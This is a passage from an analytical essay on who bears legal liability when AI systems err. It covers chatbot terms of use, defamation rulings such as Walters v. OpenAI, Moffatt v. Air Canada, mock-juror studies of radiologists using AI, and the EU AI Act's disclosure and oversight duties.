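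Warnings may help a manufacturer most when a court considers punitive damages. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), another Autopilot case, a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages, noting that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, relies on that decision in its brief for Tesla and also argues that McGee ignored the warnings and bore most of the fault. The jury in McGee's case also heard accusations that Tesla had hidden crash data, which may have contributed to the $200 million punitive award. If the Eleventh Circuit struck down only that award, Tesla would still owe the bystanders $42.57 million.

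## Disclaimers in contracts and in cases about false statements

Tesla's warnings may have made McGee look more careless, but they could not set in advance what anyone would pay. In a contract, however, two parties can agree beforehand which of them will bear a loss and how much the other will owe, so AI developers put disclaimers in their terms of use as well as on the screen.

### What a chatbot user agrees to

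In terms that took effect in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) tells users of its consumer chatbot that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only", that they should not rely on it for important advice and that they use it at their own risk. The first phrase attracted attention online because Microsoft heavily promotes Copilot as part of Windows and its office software. Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* reports that Microsoft dismissed the wording as outdated, and ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms* reports that the company agreed it needed updating. TechSpot reports that xAI also tells users of its chatbot, Grok, that its output may contain "hallucinations" or be unsuitable for their purpose.

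These sentences work mainly as warnings. Other terms allocate losses directly, and some of them are in a general Services Agreement that Copilot users also accept. There, Microsoft (2025) limits what a user can recover if something goes wrong. When Microsoft (2026) summarised the most notable changes in its September 2026 update, it listed none to the clauses on warranties or damages. Across the two documents, users agree to the following:

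| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
| No warranty | Microsoft does not promise that Copilot's answers are accurate or that it will work as intended |
| Cap on damages | A user can recover at most one month's fee, or $10 if the service is free |
| Excluded losses | A user cannot recover lost profits, indirect losses or punitive damages |
| Sole responsibility | The user alone answers for tasks Copilot performs at her request and for any answer she publishes |
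| Indemnity | The user covers Microsoft's losses and legal fees from claims that arise from her use of Copilot |
| Arbitration | Users in the United States take most disputes to a private arbitrator and cannot bring a class action |

Suppose a free user misses a tax deadline because of a wrong answer and has to pay a $5,000 penalty. If a jury found Microsoft negligent and put 10% of the fault on her, she would receive $4,500. Under the cap, she would receive $10. Few people would go to arbitration over $10, and the ban on class actions stops users from pooling their small claims.

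The indemnity goes further because it covers claims by people who never used Copilot. If a user posts Copilot's false answer about a neighbour and the neighbour sues Microsoft, the neighbour's claim is unaffected, but the user has agreed to reimburse Microsoft for it.

Contracts between businesses can shift much larger losses. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* quotes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft legal statement, under which how far a business can pass losses up the chain usually depends on warranties, indemnities, limitations and exclusions. Suppose a court orders the hospital to pay its patient $1 million and finds the developer 40% at fault. The hospital could normally recover $400,000 from the developer. But if its licence validly caps the developer's liability at $100,000, the hospital bears the other $300,000, however misleading the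 "85%" was.

### When courts refuse to enforce the terms

Microsoft treats the use of Copilot as agreement to its terms. American courts generally look for reasonable notice of the terms and some act that shows agreement. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the Second Circuit refused to enforce software terms that users could find only by scrolling down past the download button. A user who clicks "I agree" beside a visible link to the terms has usually made a contract, even if she never opens it.

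Unlike assumption of risk by conduct, a contract does not depend on what the user knew about the danger. A user who clicks to accept a contract can therefore lose her legal claim without learning what she would need to know to deserve blame.

Courts can also strike out a term as unconscionable, which roughly means that it is grossly one-sided and the weaker party had no real chance to negotiate it. Users don't negotiate a chatbot's terms, so the argument usually turns on how harsh the terms are. A $10 liability cap looks harsh to someone who has lost her savings. The developer can answer that it could not offer a free service if it had to insure every user against every wrong answer.

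Terms of use protect a company least when someone suffers a physical injury. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a Los Angeles hospital made a patient sign away his right to sue for negligence before it would admit him. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the release, largely because people who need a hospital cannot realistically refuse its conditions. For new products, the Restatement (Third) goes further and provides that a seller's disclaimers do not bar or reduce a valid claim for harm to a person. Whether ChatGPT is a product therefore matters more here than in claims about warnings. If it is a service, OpenAI can more easily argue that a user gave up her claim. Statutes in England and the European Union restrict such terms further.

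None of these terms can bind the hospital's patient, who made no agreement with the developer.

### Why a notice matters more when the harm comes from words

A false statement usually does harm only if someone believes it, so a notice that discourages belief can remove part of the legal claim. By contrast, a bleed missed on a scan injures the patient even if a notice appeared beside the scan.

Someone who sues for negligent misstatement, meaning a careless false statement, must show that the speaker owed a duty of care and that it was reasonable to rely on the statement. In the leading English case, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency asked about a client's finances. The client's bank gave a favourable answer "without responsibility", and the agency lost money when the client failed. The House of Lords held that people who give information can owe a duty of care, but that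 the bank's disclaimer showed it had not accepted one.

Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* gives a good reason not to extend this rule to every chatbot. It would be odd if a general disclaimer removed all duty from a person who gave detailed legal or medical advice for a fee. The bank had attached its disclaimer to a single reply, whereas a chatbot's notice accompanies thousands of answers, many of them detailed and personal, and the developer charges some users for them.

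In defamation, the claimant must show that readers would take the statement as a fact that damages his reputation. The claimant is usually not the person who saw the disclaimer. A disclaimer shown to a chatbot's user can still help defeat his claim, because it affects what the user believed about him.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, and asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. ChatGPT's replies included warnings that it could not open his link and that the case was more recent than its training data. It then generated a false summary in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who was on the foundation's board and had the real complaint, established within about 90 minutes that the accusation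 was false. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia for defaming him to Riehl.

In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds. The first was that the summary had no defamatory meaning. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her conclusion that a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as "actual facts" without trying to verify it. OpenAI's repeated notices were only part of the support for that conclusion. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* also lists the warnings about the link and the training data, the complaint that Riehl already had, and his earlier experience of ChatGPT's "flat-out fictional responses".

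The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that releasing a chatbot known to invent things was careless in itself, but Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company had been. According to the ABA Journal, she also counted the warnings among OpenAI's efforts to avoid harm. Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. According to AEI, an American think tank, he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this output would probably be false. Public figures will often face that difficulty with a chatbot, since no employee reads an answer before the user does. A person who had already complained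 about the same false statement would have a stronger case.

The third ground was damages. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction.

Lawyers disagree about how much the disclaimer contributed. Benesch, an American law firm, describes the court as finding no defamatory meaning because OpenAI had explicitly warned users. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) gives equal weight to Riehl's admission that he did not believe the output. That reading fits the court's order better. Without the notices, Riehl would still have doubted the output and had the real complaint, and Walters would still have had no damages to claim. If the notices had been the same and an employer had believed the accusation and refused to hire Walters, the first and third grounds would both have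 been much weaker.

Goldman points out that if disclaimers alone were enough, nobody could win this kind of lawsuit, and he thinks the case is too weak to be much of a guide to stronger ones. *Starbuck v. Google*, filed in Delaware in October 2025, might be a harder test. The plaintiff alleges that Google's chatbot generated false accusations of sexual assault and a false criminal record. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, adds that disclaimers may count for less as people come to trust AI and stop checking it.

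A confidence score on a particular answer could also undermine the general notice. If ChatGPT had marked the accusation "95% confident", a reader would have had more reason to treat it as fact. Even a modest score might not protect the developer. In English law, for example, it can be defamatory merely to say that there are reasonable grounds to suspect someone of a crime, so "60% likely to have embezzled" could still support a claim.

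### Two German rulings against AI companies

In August 2025, the Grok account on X posted that Campact, a German campaigning association, got a large share of its money from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any state money. Hamburg's regional court ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG Hamburg, 2025). The judges found that users would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts. They did not accept that people would discount the post because an AI had written it. They also found that xAI had adopted the posts as its own by presenting them on its account.

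The ruling did not discuss a disclaimer, and xAI offered no evidence that the claim was true. It is still a useful contrast with the Georgia case, because the Hamburg court asked how an average reader would understand a public post, while Cason asked how a reader in Riehl's position would understand a private answer. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes that the exchange was publicly accessible, which is how Campact found it.

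In May 2026, a Munich court prohibited most of the disputed statements in a Google AI overview about two related publishers (LG München I, 2026). A search for one publisher's name together with the German word for "scam" had produced an overview linking them to fraud and subscription traps. The publishers said that Google's AI had confused them with unrelated companies. Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and was liable only if it failed to act after learning of an obvious violation. The court rejected that defence. According to the published summary of the decision, the overviews are Google's own content, so Google is directly liable and cannot use the legal protections for search engines and hosts.

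Google had labelled the text "Overview with AI", and users could click a symbol beside it for further explanation. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing the news site The Decoder, reports that the court found the disclaimer insufficient. The published summary bases liability on Google's responsibility for the text and does not mention a notice, so the case is better evidence about who is responsible for an AI's words than about what a warning should say.

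Neither ruling directly contradicts *Walters*. The German claimants sought orders to stop the statements, which German law allows without proof of fault or financial loss. Walters sought damages and failed to prove either. The same notice could therefore help a developer avoid damages for a false statement in one country but give it little defense against an order to stop publishing a similar one in another.

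### A company's own chatbot: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. The chatbot answered that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The answer linked to the airline's policy, which contradicted it, as Deeth Williams Wall's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* explains. Moffatt bought a full-price ticket, and Air Canada refused him the discount.

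He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and won in February 2024. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, its chatbot's statement was wrong, the airline had been negligent in making it, he had relied on it, and he had lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

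Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from an agent or representative, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was "just a part of" the airline's website. Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, identifies this passage as one of the two most important.

The correct policy was one click away, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another. That view of how people behave is sensible, since participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment also left most of the AI's sources unopened. It also distinguishes his case from Riehl's, because Moffatt was asking an airline about its own fares, while Riehl had good reasons to doubt a general-purpose chatbot's account of someone else's lawsuit.

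The tribunal said little about what a clear disclaimer would have achieved. Air Canada also relied on the conditions of its tariff, but it never gave the tribunal the relevant text. The ruling does not bind any other court, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. A company that displayed "this chatbot may be wrong, so check our fares page before you book" would have a better defence than Air Canada did, but it would have to explain why it used an unreliable chatbot to answer questions about its own prices.

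### English law on chatbots' false statements

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considered situations like Moffatt's in its July 2026 legal statement. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Taskforce's view is that a business could be liable if it presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf, or if it represents, even by implication, that the chatbot's answers are true. A court would probably treat a chatbot on a company's website this way. To decide whether the company was negligent, the court should look at how the company designed, tested and deployed the chatbot, not just at the wrong answer.

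Someone who passes on information merely as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. For example, someone who forwards a chatbot's answer with the words "this is what ChatGPT gave me, I haven't checked it" makes a true statement about where the answer came from. If she forwards the same text as her own advice, she makes a statement about the subject itself.

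Companies may try to use the same distinction. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) advises businesses to tell users that a chatbot may be wrong and does not speak for them. That advice makes sense for a general research tool but is less convincing for a customer-service chatbot, whose purpose is to give customers the company's answers. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), no English authority has yet decided whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of a person.

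Deceit is harder to prove than negligence because it requires a dishonest speaker. The taskforce suggests that a person would be liable for an AI's false statement only if they knew enough about what it would contain and intended others to act on it, or were reckless about whether it was true. A notice that the AI may err is some evidence of honesty, but it would be much weaker evidence if the company knew that a particular answer was false and let the chatbot repeat it.

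The taskforce also discusses users who share the blame for their own losses. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it will expose him to serious hazards and that he could avoid them by taking another road. He would probably recover less in damages. But he knows about the hazards on that route, which is far more than a user learns from "AI can make mistakes".

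On defamation, the taskforce suggests that a person publishes an AI's statement if they "participated in, or authorised" its publication. They are more likely to meet this test if they review the output first or deliberately use AI to make public statements in the course of business. The test could discourage companies from checking AI output, since doing so may make them easier to identify as the publisher. But a company that skips the review will publish more false statements, and may still count as the publisher if it uses AI to address the public for business.

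Mishcon de Reya point out that the statement does not bind the courts, though judges will probably consider it. An English claimant in Walters's position would not have to prove negligence, but would have to show that the accusation had caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to his reputation. Tedone thinks this would be difficult if the only reader did not believe it. A notice might help the developer by making the reader sceptical, but the developer could not rely on that argument if the reader believed the accusation and repeated it to the claimant's employer.

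## How blame falls on professionals who use AI

The developer's contract cannot bind the patient, but what the developer tells the doctor may still defeat part of the patient's claim. The doctor also has professional duties, so jurors may judge her for how she used the software as well as for the injury.

### The learned intermediary doctrine

The maker of an ordinary product must warn the people who use it. For prescription drugs and many medical devices, American law requires the maker to warn the doctor instead, under a rule called the learned intermediary doctrine. The Drug and Device Law Blog, which favours manufacturers, quotes a court as finding that every state has adopted the doctrine in some form. Xu (2026) notes in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* that the civil-law countries of the European Union have no exact equivalent.

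California's supreme court explained the doctrine in a case about electroconvulsive therapy. Michelle Himes had 26 sessions for severe depression and says they caused permanent brain damage and memory loss. She sued Somatics, which made the device, for failing to warn her doctor of those risks. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, Justice Groban (2024) wrote that a device maker's duty is to warn the doctor, because the doctor has the training to weigh a treatment's risks and knows the patient's needs. A maker that warns the doctor adequately has met its duty, so if the doctor fails to pass the warning on, the patient has a claim against the doctor but not the maker.

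This is the clearest way a disclosure could move legal responsibility from developer to user, since the patient never has to see it. It is uncertain whether "85% confident" would be enough of a warning. Groban explains that makers need not warn about risks doctors already know, but must warn about significant risks that doctors generally don't know. A radiologist learns nothing new from "AI can make mistakes." The 85% score adds information, but a radiologist couldn't tell from it that the software often misses small bleeds. If the developer knew about that weakness and doctors did not, disclosing the score alone would probably not meet the developer's duty to warn.

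The developer also could not rely on its original tests indefinitely. *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (2024) explains that makers must keep reviewing research and reports of harm to check that existing warnings are sufficient.

Some scholars doubt that the doctrine suits AI at all. It assumes that a doctor can evaluate what the maker tells her, and Xu argues that she often can't when a system generates fluent but false reasons. In Xu's invented example, an AI recommends the full dose of a blood thinner for an 82-year-old who should get half, and cites guideline text that doesn't exist. A busy doctor approves the dose and the patient bleeds. The example is weaker than it looks because the doctor could have quickly checked the dose in the drug's prescribing information, though she would have no such reference for a scan.

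Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, warns that courts' faith in doctors' expertise may leave injured patients without compensation. The hospital's patient would lose both his failure-to-warn claim against the developer and his negligence claim against the doctor if the developer adequately warned the doctor and responsible doctors would have relied on the reading. He might still argue that the software should have had a safer design.

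If the warning was inadequate, the hospital's patient would have to prove that a better one would have prevented his injury. Somatics argued that Himes had to show that a stronger warning would have changed her doctor's recommendation. The court held that she could also win by showing that her doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment, even though the doctor still recommended it. The hospital's patient could similarly argue that a prudent person who knew about the missed small bleeds would have stayed overnight.

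The court did not decide what happens when a doctor never reads the manufacturer's warnings, which Somatics said was true of Himes's doctor. That question matters for software whose users have stopped noticing its messages.

A developer may also avoid a duty of care, even without a confidence score, by leaving the medical decision to someone else. In *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023), an Alabama case, software labelled patients' heart tests "normal" or "abnormal". The opinion on FindLaw records testimony that HeartWise did not exercise clinical judgment for the clinic's patients. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, the software licence left the clinic responsible for interpreting scans and making diagnoses, so the court held that HeartWise owed no duty of care on those matters. The patient had not signed the licence, but it still weakened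 his side's negligence claim because it showed what the company had agreed to do.

When a patient asks a chatbot about his medicines, he gets the answer without a doctor's involvement. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that the developer then owes its duty directly to the patient, so the developer could not rely on a doctor to interpret its warnings.

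They also think doctors may come to share the blame for chatbot advice that patients sought on their own. In a 2024 survey they cite, 21.5% of 2,406 American adults had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medication because of it. If such use becomes common enough, a careful doctor may have to ask patients about it. A patient who read the chatbot's disclaimer and stopped taking a drug anyway could then have a claim against a doctor who never asked.

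### Mock jurors and a missed bleed

Most malpractice cases settle before trial, and courts have decided few that involve AI. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues gave 652 people a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed, and 682 others one in which the radiologist missed a cancer. Each participant decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

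The researchers varied what the AI had found and what participants learned about its errors. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share who sided with the patient:

| What participants read | Missed bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
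| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

People were more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI. In the bleed case, the share who did so was about 17 percentage points higher than when the radiologist used no AI. Agreeing with a mistaken AI did not significantly help the radiologist, but with about 130 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

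In the bleed case, telling participants the AI's error rate reduced blame on the radiologist whether she had agreed with the AI or overruled it. The reductions in the cancer case were much smaller, at 7.1 and 5.6 points, and could easily be due to chance.

These rates resemble confidence scores. If 1% of an AI's negative results are wrong, the average negative result is 99% likely to be right. But the researchers gave the rates to jurors judging the case afterwards, and did not test how seeing one before deciding would affect a radiologist. The rates also reduced blame on the doctor, whereas a disclosure that transferred responsibility to her would have increased it. The jurors did not judge the developer, so the study cannot show whether any blame shifted to it.

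In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the 50% rate well. Another plausible explanation for the 1% rate is that following an AI that is nearly always right seems reasonable.

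If any reminder that AI is fallible makes jurors more sympathetic, the 15% error rate of the software used by the hospital's doctor should help her. If jurors instead ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the reading, the same rate could hurt her, especially if she had time to check. The study tested only one rate for negative results, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Reading the scan twice

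In a 2026 experiment, Bernstein and colleagues told 282 people about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, she read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and in the other she read it both before and after. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the patient when she read it once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she read it twice.

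The radiologist made the same mistake and overruled the same correct warning in both versions, so the 22-point difference is good evidence that people judge how a professional reached a decision as well as whether it was right. A hospital could use this finding by having doctors record their own reading before the software displays its score, which would also keep the score from influencing that reading.

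Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that a second reading slows radiologists down, and says each practice must weigh the delay against the lower legal risk. AJMC (2026) also points out in its report of the study that it is unknown whether reading twice would protect a doctor when the AI misses the bleed too. In that case, the second reading might look like diligence or like another missed chance to find the bleed.

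Fear of liability could also make doctors defer to AI against their own judgment. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird warns, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A doctor who thinks a flag is a false alarm can protect herself by ordering another test, but this worries the patient and someone has to pay for the test. If half of the AI's flags are wrong, as in the bleed case, many of those tests will be unnecessary.

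### Accepting and rejecting advice

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356, after excluding those who failed comprehension checks and a few others. Participants read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

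Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts usually appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide malpractice cases. Higher ratings mean that the doctor's decision seemed more reasonable:

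| | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted nonstandard advice | Rejected nonstandard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

Every group thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. A doctor who rejected it went against both the AI and normal medical practice, so comparing doctors who gave the same treatment is more informative. Among Americans in 2020, a doctor who gave the unusual dose was rated 5.09 for reasonableness if the AI had recommended it and 3.87 if the AI had advised against it. The AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points, and by the same amount for doctors who gave the standard dose.

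By 2023, the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points among Americans. The overall pattern held, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the effect was about a third of its earlier size. Changing attitudes to AI might explain the decline, or differences in the question's wording or in who took part. Whatever the reason, the protection a doctor gets from following AI may be modest.

The AI in these cases gave advice without stating how sure it was, so it worked much like a colleague's second opinion. A recommendation marked "55% confident" might protect a doctor less than one marked "95% confident". The participants also didn't hear competing expert witnesses argue about whether to trust the AI, as they would have in a real trial.

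### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe the worry that professionals will take the blame for machines. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision.

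One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They made serious errors, but automation had also left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control to them at an especially difficult moment.

A confidence score could put a doctor in the same position. If the hospital gives her thirty seconds per scan, a score of "85% confident" creates a record that she knew about the danger, even though she had no time to act on it. If she had an hour and a specialist on call, she would deserve much of the blame.

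Experiments suggest that people give a human more responsibility when their teammate is an AI than when it is another person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with a total of 1,801 people. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or a colleague. In the story, an investigation found that the team had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing indicated which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

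When they judged someone else, participants gave the employee about 65 points if the teammate was an AI and 51 to 55 if it was a person. When they imagined being the employee, they gave themselves 48 to 59 points if they worked with an AI and 41 to 48 if they worked with a colleague. The increase in the second group is surprising because people usually try to avoid blame, and these participants had no evidence that they had done anything wrong.

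Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference partly to participants' belief that AI has less freedom to choose. This belief statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect in the study that measured it. But participants reported the belief and assigned responsibility in the same sitting, so the researchers could not establish that one caused the other.

The scale was also limited because it offered only the employee and the teammate, so any responsibility that participants withheld from the AI had to go to the employee. Some may have thought that the developer or the bank was to blame but had no way to say so. The studies are good evidence that people don't treat an AI as they would a colleague, but weak evidence that they would blame its user instead of its maker. The jury in the Tesla case could divide fault between the driver and the company, and it assigned a third to the company.

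### Lawyers and invented cases

In 2023, the lawyer Steven Schwartz submitted cases invented by ChatGPT to a court while representing Roberto Mata in an injury suit against the airline Avianca. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered that it was. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

Castel wrote that there is nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after the court and the airline questioned them. ChatGPT's specific assurance did not excuse Schwartz. His duty to check the cases existed before he opened the program, so he would have been responsible even without its general notice.

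In the 2025 English case *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a solicitor filed documents that cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. His client had done the research, partly with AI, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking. The High Court referred the solicitor to his regulator, although he had not used the AI himself and so had no reason to see any warning it displayed.

Such cases are now common. By November 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin had more than 500 legal decisions involving material that AI invented. Many concern people who represented themselves, so the number of lawyers punished is smaller.

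Lawyers fit the idea of a moral crumple zone poorly because they can usually find out within minutes whether a case exists, whereas a doctor who doubts a scan reading has no database where she can look up the answer. Courts that punish lawyers are also enforcing a duty owed to the court, and do not decide whether the developer owes anything to the lawyer or the client. A client who lost a case because of an invented citation could sue the lawyer for negligence. If the lawyer then tried to recover the money from the developer, the developer's terms of use would probably limit the claim.

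### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied an AI's stated confidence and measured how jurors then assigned legal liability. The closest study, by LaRocco and colleagues, surveyed clinicians, not potential jurors, and asked about responsibility in general rather than legal liability.

A direct test could use the hospital case. All participants would read about the same scan, decision and injury, but different groups would be told that the doctor's screen showed no score, "60% confident", "99% confident" or only a general notice. Participants would then divide the blame among the doctor, the hospital and the developer, which would show whether any extra blame on the doctor was shifted from the developer or from the hospital. Other versions could vary whether the score was calibrated and whether the doctor had time to act on it.

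The experiment would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in how often people find the doctor liable. Those groups would be about three times as large as the ones in Bernstein and colleagues' study of the missed bleed.

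## What legislation lets a disclosure do

Judges and juries decide how a disclosure affects liability after an injury, but a legislature can settle part of the question in advance. It can require developers to disclose how accurate their systems are, and it can prevent companies from avoiding liability by displaying a notice. The European Union has done both, in two separate laws. American rules are narrower and come mostly from the states.

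### The AI Act's chain of duties

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that already need independent safety checks, such as many medical devices, and AI for sensitive purposes, such as choosing whom to interview for a job. The hospital's scan reader would probably be high-risk, because diagnostic software is usually a medical device. A general-purpose chatbot usually would not be, so these duties usually don't cover a chatbot's disclaimer that "AI can make mistakes".

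The chain starts with the developer. The European Commission's *Article 13*, an online copy of the amended text, requires the developer to give deployers clear instructions stating the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. When appropriate, the instructions must also cover the system's performance on particular groups of people. If the scan reader's developer knew that the software missed small bleeds, it would have to tell the hospital.

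Article 13 requires developers to give deployers, where applicable, the information they need to interpret the output, so a hospital could reasonably expect the instructions to explain what an "85%" confidence score is a percentage of. The article does not require a confidence score on each output or mention calibration. A developer could therefore report that its software is right on 95% of all scans without reporting how often it is right when it reports 85% confidence.

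The developer must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people assigned to this task be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements resemble the knowledge and control that philosophers usually consider necessary for blame.

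Article 14 has a stricter rule for AI that identifies people from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can exempt the police from this requirement as disproportionate. Such an exemption could cover police investigations like the one that led to Robert Williams's wrongful arrest.

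The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital, as the deployer, to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gave its doctor thirty seconds per scan and nobody to consult would struggle to show that it had supported her. None of the three articles places a duty on the doctor.

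### Why the duties do not apply yet

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI for the listed sensitive purposes, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as the scan reader. A model already on the market by the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the rules until its developer significantly changes the design.

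The developer's duties may also be reduced. The amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission relax particular requirements for regulated products where other EU safety law gives equal or better protection. That power covers Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26, so the hospital's duties would stay the same.

Developers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the 2026 amendment makes clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

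### A duty to make people aware of their own bias

A developer might try to satisfy Article 14 with another standing disclaimer, such as "Beware of relying too much on this system". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, consider this a serious risk. They argue that such a notice should not be enough because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and the evidence on habituation supports them.

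Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act gives the duty only to the developer, when the hospital should share it. Automation bias depends partly on the screen, which the developer designs, and partly on workload, tiredness and training, which the hospital controls. Article 14 mentions the bias only in the developer's duties. They think courts could read a matching duty for the hospital into Article 26, but the text does not state one.

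The rule could even encourage misleading scores. A developer that wants to show it has discouraged over-reliance might understate its software's confidence scores, although understated confidence made the AI's advice less useful in Li and colleagues' photo experiment.

Article 14 addresses a real problem. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. This is a share of errors, not of scans, so it does not show that the clinicians would have done better without the AI.

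### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives an injured patient a claim for damages. The AI Act imposes duties on companies but does not create such a claim. The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and defines software as a product, while American courts still disagree about whether software is one.

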